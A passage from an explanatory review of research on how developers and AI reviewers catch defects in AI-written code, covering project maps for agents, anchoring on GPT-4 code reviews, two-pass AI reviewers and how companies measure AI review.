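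People's opinions changed much more clearly than their results. They rated checking as significantly easier with both new tools and felt more in control. One said that with the chat's fixed assumptions they would "just go with it". Another felt less need to validate the result in Stepwise because they had inspected each step. That is reasonable if they inspected the steps well, but steps that each look right can still fail in combination, as *SpecBench* found with features that passed their own tests.

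Besides the splitting, the statistics that Phasewise displayed for each column may also have helped. One participant noticed from them that the AI had failed to filter out some television dramas with the genre "Unknown". As with the live values in LEAP, seeing the data revealed the error.

### A map of the project

Agents can change many files at once, and programmers may not know how the files fit together. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a map of the project beside the chat with the agent. A language model divides the project into about eight modules by function and draws labelled arrows between them. Modules blink while the agent works on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the programmer's next request.

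The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the map and chat or the chat alone. Each developer had an agent add three features, one building on another, to a real Python program that converts text into web pages. They then answered questions about the project and could still consult the interface.

| Median score | Map and chat | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had added (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
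| Finding relationships between components (0–18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Finding exact places in the code (0–5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental demand (0–6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort (0–6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

The two groups hardly differed in their understanding of the new features, the main outcome, and both scored only about a third of the points. The map seems to have helped people see how parts of the project related to one another, and possibly made them worse at locating code, but with eight people in each group, chance could explain either difference. The clearest result was in speed. Developers with chat alone took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the map kept roughly the same pace. Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and they leave it for another study to test.

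The experiment did not measure how many defects developers caught. The researchers planted none, and all 48 attempts passed the supplied tests. All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, so the lower trust should not be read as a sign of better checking. On 19 occasions the map marked modules affected by the agent's work, and in nine of those cases the developer looked at an affected part before making the next request. Developers wanted other ways to judge correctness. One asked for diffs, and another wanted to write tests that the agent could not see.

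A map could still expose some defects. If a programmer asks for a change to billing and the map also highlights the login module, the programmer has an obvious reason to ask why. But the map would highlight the billing module in the same way whether or not the new code subtracted refunds.

### Reviewing after an AI has reviewed

An AI reviewer can point to a specific line and explain what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment at OpenAI, found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The models are long out of date, but there is still a trade-off between catching more bugs and reporting more false ones.

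Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how starting from an AI's review affects human reviewers. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carry out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they began with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. In the rest, they began with a review that the researchers had written but presented as automated, which listed every planted problem.

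| | Alone | GPT-4's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the review supplied (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added very few. If people and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, together they should have found about 71% (the 42% plus half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed). Perhaps GPT-4 mostly found problems people would have found anyway. But its reviews also seem to have narrowed the search. Developers who started from them added about 4.7 problems of their own, compared with 7.7 for those working alone, and different reviewers tended to comment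 on the same lines. This is *anchoring*, in which a starting point has too much influence on what people do next.

GPT-4 missed a planted bug in a function that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8. The two bases give the same result for 0 through 7, so a quick test with 5 would pass, but 10 would come out as `12` instead of `A`. A reviewer who spends time on GPT-4's comments about other lines is less likely to notice the wrong base.

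Developers kept about four-fifths of the comments in GPT-4's reviews, so they considered few of them false alarms. But two independent developers rated the extra problems GPT-4 raised as less serious than the planted ones, and some were little more than requests for a comment in code that was already clear. Starting from an AI review saved no time, even when the review was complete, and did not make people more confident.

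The estimates are rough. Under the researchers' model, the data are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. Only about 14 of the 48 problems made the code do the wrong thing, and the rest concerned issues such as structure and documentation. People, not AI, wrote all the programs. Still, the complete review suggests that a team would catch more defects with a better AI reviewer, even if developers kept nearly everything it reported and looked less hard elsewhere. The defects the team missed would then increasingly be the ones the AI missed.

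Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This would keep the person's search independent, much as choosing an ingredient before seeing the AI's advice did in the meal experiment.

### A second look from another model

Teams often use another AI for the second look instead. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight cases and ran each version of an AI reviewer three times on every case. The reviewer found the defect in 14 of 24 runs with one pass, and in 22 of 24 when a second, blind pass was added.

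The 24 runs are not independent, because each of the eight defects was tested three times and the reviewer will probably find an easy one every time. The improvement is significant if the runs are treated as independent (p = 0.017), but not after Kwon allowed for the repetition (p = 0.0625). Another two-pass version found the defect in 18 of 24 runs and made no errors in 178 claims about the code, so a second pass doesn't necessarily produce many false alarms. Eight defects are too few to establish either the improvement or the low rate of false alarms.

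Whether AI reviewers catch a bug may depend more on the kind of defect than on the number of review passes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude reviewed the functions first, and then a panel of four models from three families reviewed them. In both cases, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function.

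The models did well when the code contained a clue to the fault, but badly when the code was sensible and only an unstated convention made it wrong. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. In all five of its reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the method correct.

An AI reviewer can miss an error when it hasn't been told which rule the code should follow. Suppose the rate is 2% after one year and 4% after two, and a program needs the rate for 18 months. A straight line between the two rates gives 3%, while a company that keeps the earlier rate until the next date would want 2%. Both rules are easy to program, and a reviewer can't tell from tidy code that returns 3% that the company wanted 2%. A different model would lack the same information, so giving the reviewer the missing rule would probably help more than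 switching to a rival developer's model.

A reviewer using a different model could still plausibly catch mistakes that the coding model tends to repeat. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing this by planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the coding model, a related model or an independent one. The researchers could not do this with their own data because it did not identify the models or the true defects.

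### What companies measure

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI built because its agents were producing more code than people could thoroughly check. In a talk on the system, Trębacz reported that it reviewed every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could see the whole project instead of only the changed lines. That makes sense, because the changed lines alone wouldn't show, for example, that an agent had fixed a bug in one place and left it in another.

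According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The other comments were not necessarily false alarms, since a programmer may agree with a comment but decide that the fix isn't worth the trouble. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a Google tool for which programmers resolved 40% of the comments, and another deployment in which they resolved 73.8% but took longer to close their pull requests.

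All these figures describe the comments the AI made, so they can't show how many defects it missed. OpenAI favoured *precision* (the share of reported problems that are real) over *recall* (the share of real problems that are reported) so that developers would not lose patience with false alarms. As an invented example, suppose ten of 100 changes are defective and an AI reviewer makes six comments, five of them right. Developers will be pleased because 83% of the comments are correct, but half of the defects remain. Trębacz also names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

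Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues said that AI review improved the quality and speed of their reviews, and they used it partly to decide where to look. Using it this way helps if the AI picks out the dangerous parts of a large change, but it also led the developers who started from GPT-4's review to neglect the rest of the code.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes Meta's randomised trial of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to code authors and collapsed them for reviewers. Meta treated this as the safe design, but the trial measured time, not defects, so it can't show whether the reviewers' extra time was wasted or was the only time a second person looked closely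 at the AI's fix.

### Small changes, approved plans and review by risk

There is little evidence that people catch more defects when they keep changes small, approve the agent's plan before it writes code, use a separate model for review, or review risky changes more carefully. All four practices are sensible, and teams are often advised to follow them.

Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested small changes directly, though not with AI-written code. In their small controlled experiment, developers reviewed either one large change or the same work split into coherent parts. Those who reviewed the split change reported fewer false problems but found no more of the real defects. The Stepwise result is consistent with the advice to use smaller steps but doesn't confirm it.

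Splitting work into smaller changes can also hide a defect that appears only when two changes are combined, so someone still has to test the combined result. Suppose one change stores refunds as negative numbers, and another subtracts refunds from the balance. A reviewer could reasonably approve either one alone. Together they turn a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 into a balance of 80 instead of 0, because subtracting −40 adds 40.

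Phasewise let people correct its assumptions and plan before it wrote the code, so it was a partial trial of approving the plan first. People using it missed ten problems, compared with 13 using chat, but the difference is too small to support the approach. Experienced developers do seem to find planning worthwhile. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 of them supervising agents, then analysed developers' discussions on Reddit. In those discussions, they found people concentrating their effort on planning and passing some of the supervision to other agents. The study examined how developers organise this work and did not test whether it catches more errors.

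The evidence on using a separate model as the reviewer comes from the small experiments with planted bugs. None of them had human reviewers, so they don't show whether people catch more defects with comments from a second model than with comments from the model that wrote the code.

None of the experiments described so far tested whether matching review to risk improves detection. Kamalı and colleagues propose a staged process that includes risk-aware review, with AI helping at each stage and people making the key decisions, but they do not report a trial of it. Rahman and colleagues leave it to future research to find out which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written changes.

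Matching review to risk could help a team even if it doesn't catch more defects. A team that moves an hour of review from throwaway charts to billing code may find the same number of defects, but the ones it finds would have done more harm. A trial should therefore keep total reviewing time the same and weight each missed defect by the harm it would do. It should also include risky changes that don't look risky, like the file move in which `break` became `continue`.
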